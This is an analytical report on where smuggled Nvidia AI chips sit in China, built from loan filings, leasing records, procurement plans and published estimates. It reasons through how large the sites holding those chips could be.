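The project is a $6.3 billion computing complex that the gaming company Century Huatong developed. Several firms keep servers there, and some have used them as collateral for loans. Filings with Chinese regulators describe this collateral, sometimes listing a machine's model, serial number and location. In November 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters published their findings from these filings.

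Bloomberg first reported on Shanghai Longjie, whose filings listed 22 Dell servers with H800s and 52 Super Micro servers with H100s or H200s, according to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported the hardware of two more companies, Shanghai Kezhan and Shanghai Shuoyao, in an article The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The table counts eight chips per server. The filing describes the GB200 machine only as a server, so it could be one tray with four chips or a full rack with 72.

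| Company | Hardware listed | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Longjie | 22 Dell servers, H800 | 176 |
| Shanghai Longjie | 52 Super Micro servers, H100 or H200 | 416 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 servers, H200 | 256 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | One GB200 server | 4 to 72 |
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 |

The total is 924 to 992 chips, or roughly 1,040 to 1,210 H100-equivalents. The chips count as "installed" on the five-step scale of evidence because the filings give both the site and the hardware.

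Some of these chips may not have been smuggled. H800s could lawfully enter China until November 2023, so whether the Dell servers were legal depends on when they crossed the border. But their route looks suspicious. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with the sale, who identified Dell's customer as Aperia, the Singaporean group whose executives face fraud charges. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over "unauthorized diversion concerns". Aperia denies wrongdoing, and it is unclear how the servers got from Singapore to Shanghai.

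This links Aperia's purchases to a data centre in China, a connection the Singaporean prosecutors have not made in public. But it covers only 22 servers, and it is not known whether they are among the 917 in the charges against Shi Bingzhe.

The evidence of smuggling is stronger for the 52 Super Micro servers. RedState's *Dell Sold the Servers in Singapore* (2026), an opinion piece that relays Bloomberg's findings, dates the filing to January 2025. That was a year before Washington began considering H200 licences case by case and 19 months before the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Bloomberg could not establish whether the shipments had US approval, but approval at that date would have been a rare exception.

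A customs record supports the listing of Shanghai Kezhan's H200s. In May 2025 the company received a shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai, worth $11 million at a unit price of $264,108. That works out to about 42 machines, each priced close to the H100 servers in Greg Lui's order. The 32 H200 servers could have come from this shipment, but Kezhan's filings gave no serial numbers to confirm this.

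The best-documented machine is Shanghai Shuoyao's GB300 rack. Bloomberg used its serial number and a public warranty database to link it to Gigabyte, which traced the rack to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether that customer was Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that used a picture of the Shanghai complex in a 2024 investor presentation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that the company itself sent hardware there.

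One of these racks has about the computing power of 22 H100 servers, so a single delivery can now add as much as several of the small lots in the older cases. The racks can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that they were too big to smuggle.

### What the filings leave out

A loan filing lists the hardware a borrower has pledged, which may be a small part of what it owns, since a lender asks only for enough collateral to cover the loan. A company that buys servers with its own cash has no reason to file anything. The filings therefore can't show how many chips the site holds in total.

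These filings can also overstate the number of chips. A company may refinance the same servers and list them twice, and an address on a form doesn't prove that a machine is switched on. Loan size is no better a guide. Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) against hardware that included its rack. That rack alone could have been enough collateral, because 72 Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers would have cost more than 180 million yuan at the mainland prices CNA reported in October 2026.

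The opposite extreme is the reported design. Local media have described the complex as a home for up to 800,000 servers. If each held eight H100s, there would be 6.4 million chips, which would draw about 4.5 gigawatts before any power for cooling, or three times the capacity of all the data centres in Malaysia. The budget doesn't fit either:

$6.3 billion ÷ 800,000 ≈ $7,900 per server

An eight-chip H100 server costs more than 30 times as much. Tenants may be paying for their own hardware, so the budget alone isn't conclusive, but most of the 800,000 would surely have to be ordinary servers.

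The construction plans suggest that the developers wanted a lot of advanced chips. Bloomberg judged that Chinese chips such as Huawei's would struggle to deliver the total processing power specified in the plans with the energy supply specified. Shanghai Shuoyao has also advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s at an office complex half a kilometre away.

Shanghai Innovation Bank lent to both Shuoyao and Longjie, and a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency financed Kezhan. The owners probably did not fear confiscation, since they sent a list of their servers, with the address, to a bank and a regulator. That fits the earlier inference that nothing forces a Chinese owner to scatter smuggled chips.

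### Shanghai Century Litong

The largest group of servers in the Shanghai filings belongs to Shanghai Century Litong, which rents out computing power. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found five leasing arrangements between May and December 2024. Together they covered up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or $200 million. Four of the five listed equipment at the Yangtze River Delta complex.

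Reuters found the chip count for only one arrangement, which was for 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips in total. An arm of the state aviation and defence group AVIC financed a separate arrangement for another 128 servers, worth $57 million. At eight chips each, 512 servers would hold 4,096 chips, the number StepFun used to train Step 3.5 Flash.

The records do not establish that any of these chips were restricted, but the listed computing power suggests which models they were. The records give 989 PFLOPs (989 quadrillion operations per second) for the 1,024 chips. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so 1,024 of them would reach 1,013 quadrillion. A clerk may have rounded the total or copied the digits from the chip's data sheet. In either case, the servers probably contained H100s, H200s or H800s, which all have the same peak speed.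 A100s would have reached only about a third of that total, and H20s about a seventh.

Century Litong had an unusually good chance of obtaining H800s legally. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, which summarises an investigation by The Information, says the company became an Nvidia preferred cloud partner in October 2023, just as the United States was cutting off legal exports of H800s to China. Distributors could still sell the A800s and H800s they had in stock, and preferred partners got priority. A lease signed in 2024 could therefore cover chips that had entered China legally.

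Reuters also found an inventory of network equipment at the complex, which gives another way to estimate its size. The inventory lists more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers to a fast network, and 730 BlueField-3 units, which handle network and storage traffic. A server with eight H100s normally has one ConnectX-7 card for each chip, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 servers, or 10,000 chips. At one or two per server, the BlueField units would be enough for only 365 to 730 servers, or about 2,900 to 5,800 chips.

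Either count is several times the about 900 chips that the filings identify by model. The inventory is also the only public evidence that somebody meant to join a large number of chips at the site into clusters, since servers that work alone don't need thousands of these cards. But it lists cards, not chips, and some of the cards may have been spares or intended for resale. The same cards also work in storage machines and in servers with lawful H20s.

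Century Litong's customers have included Alibaba, Tencent and smaller AI laboratories, according to The Information. A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company had never owned or operated the complex or had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed. Tencent holds about 10% of Century Huatong and describes the stake as an investment in games. The Reuters records do not establish that Tencent bought, rented or used the servers.

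A site with thousands of chips may never run a large training job if many customers each rent a few dozen. But the owner can change that without moving any servers, by renting all the chips to one customer for a few months. A buyer with the same number of chips spread across fifty cities would have to move them to one place first.

The same network developed another large data centre in Wuhu, about 300 kilometres inland. Until early 2026, the sister of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, owned most of a company called Wuhu Century Longteng. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025. In April 2026, Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 "AI computing modules" to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan. The loan comes to about $278,000 per module, close to the price of an eight-chip server in the Lui case, so the modules may be servers holding about 2,000 chips in total. The documents don't give the chip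 model or the modules' location.

The Information makes the far larger claim that Alice Huang helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. Their estimated value is $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 per chip, which is a realistic price. But the 240,000 figure covers the whole scheme, so we can't tell from it how many chips went to any one site. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the records of its deals do not show that hardware physically went to China, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

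### The plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai

The biggest planned cluster of restricted chips is in the desert of eastern Xinjiang. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects whose documents specified more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. Bloomberg reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to a July 2025 Tom's Hardware article, *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

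About 80,500 of the chips, or 70%, were meant for a single state-owned compound in Yiwu County. If they ran as one cluster, they could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about six months. The other 38 projects would have shared about 34,500 chips, or roughly 900 each on average.

One of the larger projects belonged to the energy company Nyocor, which planned 625 servers with a total of 5,000 H100 chips. The first phase would have 250 servers and 2,000 chips, almost as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The Decoder reports that Nyocor intended to lease them to Infinigence AI, which sells computing power. It also reports that Bloomberg found no direct evidence that anyone was buying chips centrally for the 39 projects.

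None of the project documents explained where the chips would come from. Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who knew about US investigations, and to others who knew the Chinese black market. They had no doubt that restricted chips were in China, but none knew of a network that could bring 100,000 of them to one place, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that the whole country had about 25,000 restricted chips, less than a third of what the Yiwu compound alone would have needed.

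That estimate now looks low. The officials left government in January 2025, so they probably could not account for the Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China that spring. Based on price alone, those servers may have contained 8,000 to 15,000 chips. A larger national supply makes the Xinjiang plans less far-fetched than they seemed in 2025, but it doesn't show that the chips went to Xinjiang.

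Nvidia raised a practical objection, telling Bloomberg that a modern data centre needs extensive engineering support, which it does not provide for restricted products. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, but Tom's Hardware agrees that owners usually set up machines with thousands of chips with help from Nvidia's specialists. It thinks Chinese operators might still go ahead without that help and accept worse performance. The lack of support matters much more for a cluster of 80,000 chips than for one of 80.

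### What has been built in the west

By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless. A large solar power tower was already standing at Yiwu. As of late 2026, no known public evidence shows that any of the 39 sites has received the H100s or H200s in its plans.

Buildings and power lines can't show whether a site holds restricted chips. The 80,500 chips at Yiwu would draw about 56 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the servers and the cooling. A photograph or satellite image might show a power supply of that size, but the power could be for Huawei chips instead. Proof would have to come from inside the buildings or from paperwork like the loan filings in Shanghai.

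Chinese government statements describe a data centre, built in Xinjiang by mid-2025, with "24,000 PetaFLOPS" of processing power. Tom's Hardware equates this with about 12,000 H100s, which would put the site well above the middle size class. But this is a conversion of computing power, and the statements as reported do not identify the chips. The conversion also depends on numerical precision. If officials measured speed at 16 bits, the same figure would equal about 24,000 H100s.

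The second site, in Qinghai, runs on Chinese chips. State television showed that the telecoms company China Unicom had installed processors from Alibaba, MetaX and Biren at a data centre in Xining. Tomás (2025) reports in *Alibaba secures China Unicom as AI chip client* that the site has nearly 23,000 chips with a combined 3,579 petaflops, out of a planned 20,000. That is about 156 trillion operations per second per chip, less than a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed. If the petaflops figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the site has about as much computing power as 3,600 H100s.

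An operator who cannot find H100s may therefore open a data centre with other chips. Local authorities offered discounted electricity, subsidies and help with housing for specialists, which gave companies a reason to seek approval before they had secured the chips. The lawful H20 would have been a poor substitute, because it would take up to 770,000 H20s to match the speed of 115,000 H100s. An operator seems more likely to use Chinese chips or build a much smaller data centre. The plans are good evidence that officials and companies wanted to concentrate restricted chips, but no evidence that they did so.

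### DeepSeek's chips

People have accused DeepSeek of holding a large hidden stock of Nvidia chips since it released R1. The most common figure is 50,000 Hopper chips. Tom's Hardware breaks it down as follows:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Lawful to ship to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 30,000 | About 4,500 | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until November 2023 |
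| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |

Four-fifths of the claimed chips could therefore have reached DeepSeek legally. Together, the chips are equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s, because the H20 is much slower than the H100. If the breakdown is right, the restricted chips are 10,000 H100s, which could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about two months if they were all in one place.

Tom's Hardware describes the 50,000 chips as the cluster that trained R1. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and made R1 by training V3 further. The number makes more sense as an estimate of all the chips DeepSeek holds. A company could use its slow H20s to serve users from several sites and train on a separate cluster of H800s.

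In June 2025 a US State Department official claimed, without giving a number, that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and used shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to *To już gospodarcza wojna. DeepSeek trenował AI na przemycanych chipach* (2025), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The official also accused DeepSeek of using American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, so "access" to an H100 might mean a rented chip rather than a smuggled one.

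In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was training its next major model with thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. It said the chips had gone first to data centres in Southeast Asia and then to facilities in China, mostly in eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain than racks. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, DeepSeek might have wanted Blackwell chips because they have special hardware for sparse attention, which reduces the cost of running a model. Earlier reports also suggested that DeepSeek had struggled with Huawei's chips.

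Most accounts of the allegation give no figure beyond "thousands". PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number at 2,000 to 2,300, which may be a misreading, but 2,000 is the lowest number that "thousands" can mean. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 2,000 B200s would equal 5,000 H100s. They could pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model close behind the leaders, in about two months at 40% utilisation, or four at 20%.

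According to PhoneArena, DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. PhoneArena is a weak source for an important denial, but no better one is known. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it, but promised to pursue any tip. DeepSeek has since released V4 without saying whether it used any Nvidia chips.

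The allegation that DeepSeek has Blackwell chips remains unconfirmed. Nobody has published an invoice, a serial number or an address for the alleged chips. Six sources lend the allegation some credibility, and the Shanghai rack has since proved that Blackwell hardware can reach a Chinese data centre through Southeast Asia.

If the allegation is true, these chips would meet the highest level on the evidence scale, because thousands of them would have been used for one model. But the reports don't establish whether the chips were at one site.

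### Small laboratories and buyers without a known site

Tender documents also show some very small sites. In *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reviewed hundreds of tenders for Reuters and found ten Chinese institutions that obtained restricted chips between November 20, 2023 and February 28, 2024, just after the second round of controls. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shandong University, a space science centre and the earthquake administration of Hubei province.

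These tenders were worth between about $10,000 and $259,000 each, according to Thubron's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*. At Lui's price, the largest was worth slightly less than one server with eight H100s. The resellers may have used stock that entered China lawfully before the rules changed, but Reuters could not determine whether they did. Nvidia called the quantity a negligible fraction of its worldwide sales.

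Some larger buyers have well-documented purchases, but where they keep the chips is unknown. Sharetronic's invoices for about 2,464 chips do not show where its Shenzhen subsidiary installed them. Sharetronic says it bought the chips through legal channels, while Super Micro and Dell have no record of selling to it, according to Particle.news' *Shenzhen AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Servers With Banned Nvidia Chips*.

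The National University of Defense Technology had a contract for a 474-server cluster, but no public record confirms that the supplier delivered the servers.

### The sites compared

The table separates chips recorded in documents from chips that appear only in plans, claims or calculations. Where a document gives the number of servers, we assume each server holds eight chips.

| Site or holder | Chips documented | Chips planned, alleged or inferred | Strength of evidence |
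|---|---|---|---|
| Yangtze River Delta Project, identified models | 924 to 992 | Design for 800,000 servers of unknown type | Installed. The maker confirmed the serial number of one rack |
| Century Litong, mostly at the same complex | 1,024 in one lease; up to 4,096 in five | 2,900 to 10,000 at the complex, from network equipment | Listed at the site. Model and legal status unknown |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | 252 modules | About 2,000 chips | Pledged to a bank. Location and model unknown |
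| Yiwu compound, Xinjiang | None | 80,500 | Planned |
| Nyocor | None | 2,000 in the first phase, 5,000 in all | Planned |
| The other 37 projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai | None | About 29,500 | Planned |
| DeepSeek, H100s | None | 10,000 | Unconfirmed estimate. Site unknown |
| DeepSeek, Blackwells | None | Thousands | Six unnamed sources. DeepSeek denies it. Site unknown |
| Sharetronic, Shenzhen | About 2,464 | – | Invoices. Source, exact models and site unknown |
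| National University of Defense Technology | None confirmed | Up to 3,792 | Contract for one cluster. Chip count uncertain |
| Universities and institutes | Usually 4 to 10 per buyer | – | Tenders and contract awards. Some chips probably lawful |

The largest documented concentration of probably smuggled chips is the group of about 900 at the Yangtze River Delta Project. Three companies own these chips and nobody has shown that they share a network, so calling them a cluster would be an exaggeration. Shuoyao and Longjie have the same parent company, and their combined 664 chips are the largest identified holding there. If all the chips at the complex worked together, they could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 in about three and a half months, although mixing H800s with Blackwells in one run would be awkward.

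The largest credible allegation of smuggled chips working on one model concerns DeepSeek's Blackwells, allegedly equivalent to at least 5,000 H100s. The network equipment in Shanghai could have served a larger cluster, of up to about 10,000 chips, but the number of chips and their legal status are unknown. Yiwu's 80,500 would be far larger than both, but no public record yet shows any chips at that site.

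## What do estimates of the total imply about the size of sites?

The documented sites hold only a small part of the smuggled chips that analysts believe are in China. To the extent that estimates of the national total are accurate, they set some limits on the size of sites, because small sites could hold a large total only if there were a great many of them.

### How Epoch AI arrives at 660,000

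Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain abroad and then reach a user in China. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore estimated the total in two ways, from goods that went missing abroad (diversion) and from sales inside China (resale).

The diversion count starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
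| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | 2% |
| The broker "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2% |
| Seven others | About 8,000 | About 8,000 | 3% |
| Total, as published | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The 80,000 chips estimated for Super Micro are more than the 40,000 to 71,000 that $2.5 billion would probably buy. At 80,000 chips, the average price would be about $31,000 per chip, although half of them are supposed to be B200s.

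Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the goods may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It then takes about 20% off the whole list to allow for inaccurate reporting.

The last correction is for undiscovered cases. The study assumes that known cases are about a quarter of all diversion, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and the guess is based on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

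A rough version of the calculation, with the midpoint of each range, looks like this:

106,000 (Super Micro) + 55,000 (Megaspeed) + 30,000 (others) = 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The study instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide almost entirely because the detection rate is uncertain. In the rough version, lowering that rate from 80% to 10% raises the estimate from 190,000 to 1.5 million.

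Epoch AI estimates the resale count by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20, it allows for much bigger sellers, because Gate of the Era alone sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also adds chips that buyers import themselves. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

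The final figure, 660,000, is a weighted average of the two counts. The diversion count gets more weight because indictments often give specific quantities. The result is still closer to the resale count because both distributions have a long upper tail, so a very high draw from either one often pulls up the average. Averaging also narrows the 90% range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This is justified only if the errors in the two counts are independent, but both counts use some of the same press reports.

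### How independent are the other estimates?

The estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are lower, but of the same order.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 chips | – | – |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips (159,000 H100e) | 280,000 chips (480,000 H100e) | About 660,000 H100e |

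The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips from CNAS and added its own simulation for 2025. It counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, assuming that smugglers mostly moved H100s and H200s. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, so by Epoch AI's conversion its estimate comes to only 103,000 H100e. Using that number would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

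The resale half of the 660,000 also comes largely from CNAS. CNAS gives the range of 38 to 150 sellers, and its range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, multiplied by twelve, gives 204 to 12,000 a year. For 2025, both newer estimates rely on the Super Micro case. News of the charges raised ChinaTalk's median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its database of chip ownership on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, so later figures from that database aren't independent confirmation either.

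Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, which would amount to roughly 90,000 to 130,000 H100e, or 14% to 19% of the estimated total of 660,000. The gap is compatible with that estimate, but it covers only one route and may have innocent causes.

The estimates also describe very different kinds of trade, which can produce similar totals. CNAS thought it 95% likely that shell companies were moving small lots in 2024, and only 20% likely that cloud companies were also diverting chips in bulk, so its median mostly represents dozens of sellers with modest sales. In the 2026 diversion count, by contrast, two companies account for nine-tenths of the known H100e.

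### The smallest possible number of sites

If no site holds more than a given amount, simple division gives the smallest number of sites that could hold the total:

number of sites ≥ total ÷ capacity of the largest site

The table rounds up to whole sites. The three limits are 256 H100e; 2,048 H100e, which matches the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3; and 7,000 H100e, which is about enough for a GPT-4-sized run in three months.

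| Total smuggled | At most 256 per site | At most 2,048 per site | At most 7,000 per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1,133 sites | 142 sites | 42 sites |
| 660,000 H100e | 2,579 sites | 323 sites | 95 sites |
| 1.6 million H100e | 6,250 sites | 782 sites | 229 sites |

These are minimums because they assume every site is full. If the average site were half full, 660,000 H100e would need about 645 sites with a limit of 2,048. But some smuggled chips are probably broken or in dealers' warehouses, which would slightly lower the number of sites needed.

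Newer chips make the limits easier to reach. A site needs 256 servers to hold 2,048 H100s, but about 102 servers with B200s supply the same computing power, and 13 are enough to match 256 H100s.

If all 660,000 H100e were at 60 sites, at least one site would have 11,000 or more, because the largest site must hold at least as much as the average one. But nobody knows how many sites there are.

### Does China have enough suitable sites?

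China has plenty of data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that it had 633 "hyperscale and large" ones in 2023, and the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 operating data centres of all kinds in that province alone. Electricity isn't an obstacle either, because 2,048 H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, or perhaps 3 with the rest of the servers and the cooling.

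Most data centres don't specialise in AI, though. Hanso counts only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the usual Chinese term for those that do, in 2023. There are surely more now, but 323 sites would still be more than five times that number, and each would need 2,048 H100e of smuggled hardware. At Lui's price, that many H100s would cost about $72 million. Very few of the known buyers have spent that much. Hundreds of others may have done so without leaving a public record, especially as one company can own several sites.

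A limit of 256 chips per site is much harder to believe. Each of the 2,579 sites would need about $9 million worth of H100 servers, while the universities and institutes in public procurement records usually buy four to ten chips. Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips would fill 1,133 sites. If the totals are roughly right, sites with a few hundred chips or fewer probably can't account for most of the smuggled computing power.

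Chinese operators also have much larger sites available. By the end of 2025 the country had 42 large AI clusters, according to a National Data Administration report summarised by CCPIT (2026), a Chinese trade-promotion body. The government portal CNBayArea describes these as clusters of the 10,000-card level. In principle, the 42 clusters could hold all the chips in the low estimate.

Two sites are larger still. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports that a centre in Zhengzhou has 60,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, equal to about an eighth of the estimated smuggled total. Both run on Chinese chips, so they show only that Chinese companies can build and power sites of this size. The official count of 42 clusters, as reported, doesn't specify which chips they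 use.

Lists of known clusters can't settle the matter. Federal Reserve staff (2026) described the Chinese figures in their chart of AI clusters by country as lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and little information is public.

It is therefore possible that no site has more than 2,048 H100e of smuggled chips, but that would need an explanation, because hundreds of sites would have to grow to about that size without any growing larger. No known Chinese law gives owners a reason to stop there. ChinaTalk gives a technical reason, that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, but adds that nobody knows how well other engineers can manage without Nvidia. The lack of service would make large clusters rarer or less efficient, but it seems unlikely to keep every buyer below the size that DeepSeek used in 2024.

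### Two ways to divide the same total

A total is much less informative about the size of the largest site. The two distributions below are invented, and each adds up to 660,000 H100e.

| H100e per site | Concentrated: number of sites | Even: number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total sites | 2,221 | 440 |

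In the concentrated case, the typical site has 100 H100e, a fifteenth as much as in the even case. A random sample of ten sites would have about a 90% chance of including none with more than 1,000 H100e. But the largest site would need only about five months to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and another 20 could each train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a few weeks.

In the even case, each site is slightly smaller than DeepSeek's cluster. A site with 1,500 H100e could repeat V3's pre-training in 74 days instead of 54. Without pooling chips, each of the 440 owners could therefore train a fairly strong model but could not come close to matching the largest known run.

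Evidence that most smuggled chips arrive in small lots, or that most sites are small, is consistent both with chips being spread across many small sites and with chips being concentrated in a few large ones. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need to know about the largest sites, which a sample of typical buyers will almost certainly miss.

### Which smugglers come to light

The known cases are a poor guide to the distribution of sizes. Prosecutors mostly see schemes that buy from American companies, and they have more reason to pursue the large ones. Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods because catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier deals.

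Journalists, by contrast, mostly find dealers who advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and had direct contact with 25, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. The direction of the bias is still unclear. CNAS suspects that reporters hear more about unusually large orders, but also that they have missed some larger and more professional smugglers.

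A company that imports chips for its own use may escape both groups, because it doesn't advertise and its foreign purchasing company may look like any other customer. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips pass through intermediaries, partly because all the known diversion cases involved them. But those cases may be the easiest to find. If a few large technology companies arranged their own imports, the estimates would miss the buyers most likely to have large sites.

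The estimate of 660,000 doesn't correct for these differences, because it applies one detection rate to schemes of every size. This has little effect on the total but greatly changes the share that went through very large schemes. After the corrections for doubtful allegations, the rough calculation attributes about 129,000 H100e to the two very large schemes, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and 24,000 to the other ten cases. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, regardless of scheme size, the true total is about 610,000, and 84% of it went through very large schemes. If 60% of very large schemes are detected but only 5% of smaller ones, the total is about 695,000, and the share from very large schemes falls to 31%.

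### If one of the two big cases is wrong

The diversion count also depends heavily on two allegations that no court has tested in full. Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed is the number of chips the company imported minus the number Nvidia found at its sites, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of the missing chips went to China, the rough count falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e. If Super Micro's servers in China were worth only the $510 million that prosecutors specify, instead of at least half of the $2.5 billion, it falls to about 365,000. If both are true, it falls to about 190,000, which would fit in 93 sites of 2,048 H100e each.

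The resale count would still be 700,000, since it doesn't use either case directly. The known total could also rise, because the list of twelve cases doesn't include The Information's allegation that Megaspeed's founder helped move about 240,000 chips into China. Adding those chips would raise the total from 157,000 to about 397,000 if none of them were already on the list.

Even if both large allegations are entirely true, the chips needn't be at large sites. The indictment in the Super Micro case, as quoted by Epoch AI, says most of the servers went to China through "a network of third-party brokers". Those brokers could have delivered 141,000 H100e to a few customers or to hundreds.

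## What large clusters do the same buyers use lawfully or abroad?

A Chinese company with a few hundred smuggled chips may do its large training runs on other hardware, such as Nvidia chips that entered China legally, Chinese chips, or a rented cluster in another country. The number of smuggled chips it holds would then be a poor guide to the models it can train.

Alibaba is the best example of a buyer linked to both diverted and rented chips. Press reports name it as a customer for the diverted Super Micro servers, though it denies receiving them. Its Singapore subsidiary has prepaid for large amounts of rented computing power in Southeast Asia. A US official accused DeepSeek of both using shell companies to obtain chips and remotely using chips in Southeast Asia. For Tencent and INF Tech, the evidence below concerns only rented chips.

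### Lawful chips in China

China has more computing power from lawful chips than from smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that known diversion cases involve nearly 300,000 H100e of chips, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a lawful total of about 1.1 million H100e, compared with the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled. The figure for Chinese-made chips is uncertain because Epoch AI takes its Huawei numbers from outside analysts.

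Some lawful chips are in clusters large enough to train strong models. DeepSeek has a cluster of 2,048 H800s and StepFun has one of 4,096. Companies could legally import H800s until November 2023.

The H20 came in much larger numbers. Shilov (2025) reports in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* that Chinese companies, led by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, spent over $16 billion on it in the first three months of 2025. Epoch AI values all H20 imports before the April restriction at almost $18 billion, so some of those orders were probably still undelivered then. But if the three companies received only half of the $16 billion worth and split it equally, each got the equivalent of more than 30,000 H100s.

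The H20 is not well suited to training because it has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. A company would need roughly 13,700 H20s to match the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Companies are more likely to use H20s to answer users' queries.

After President Trump's announcement in December 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance sought a combined 400,000 H200s, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). By November 2026, several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's source. At one site, 10,000 H200s could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about two months, but it isn't known whether any of the companies has installed its chips at a single site.

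The largest known sites in China run on Chinese chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, for example, has the equivalent of an estimated 81,000 H100s. Meituan reportedly trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, though that number is poorly sourced.

### Why renting abroad was lawful

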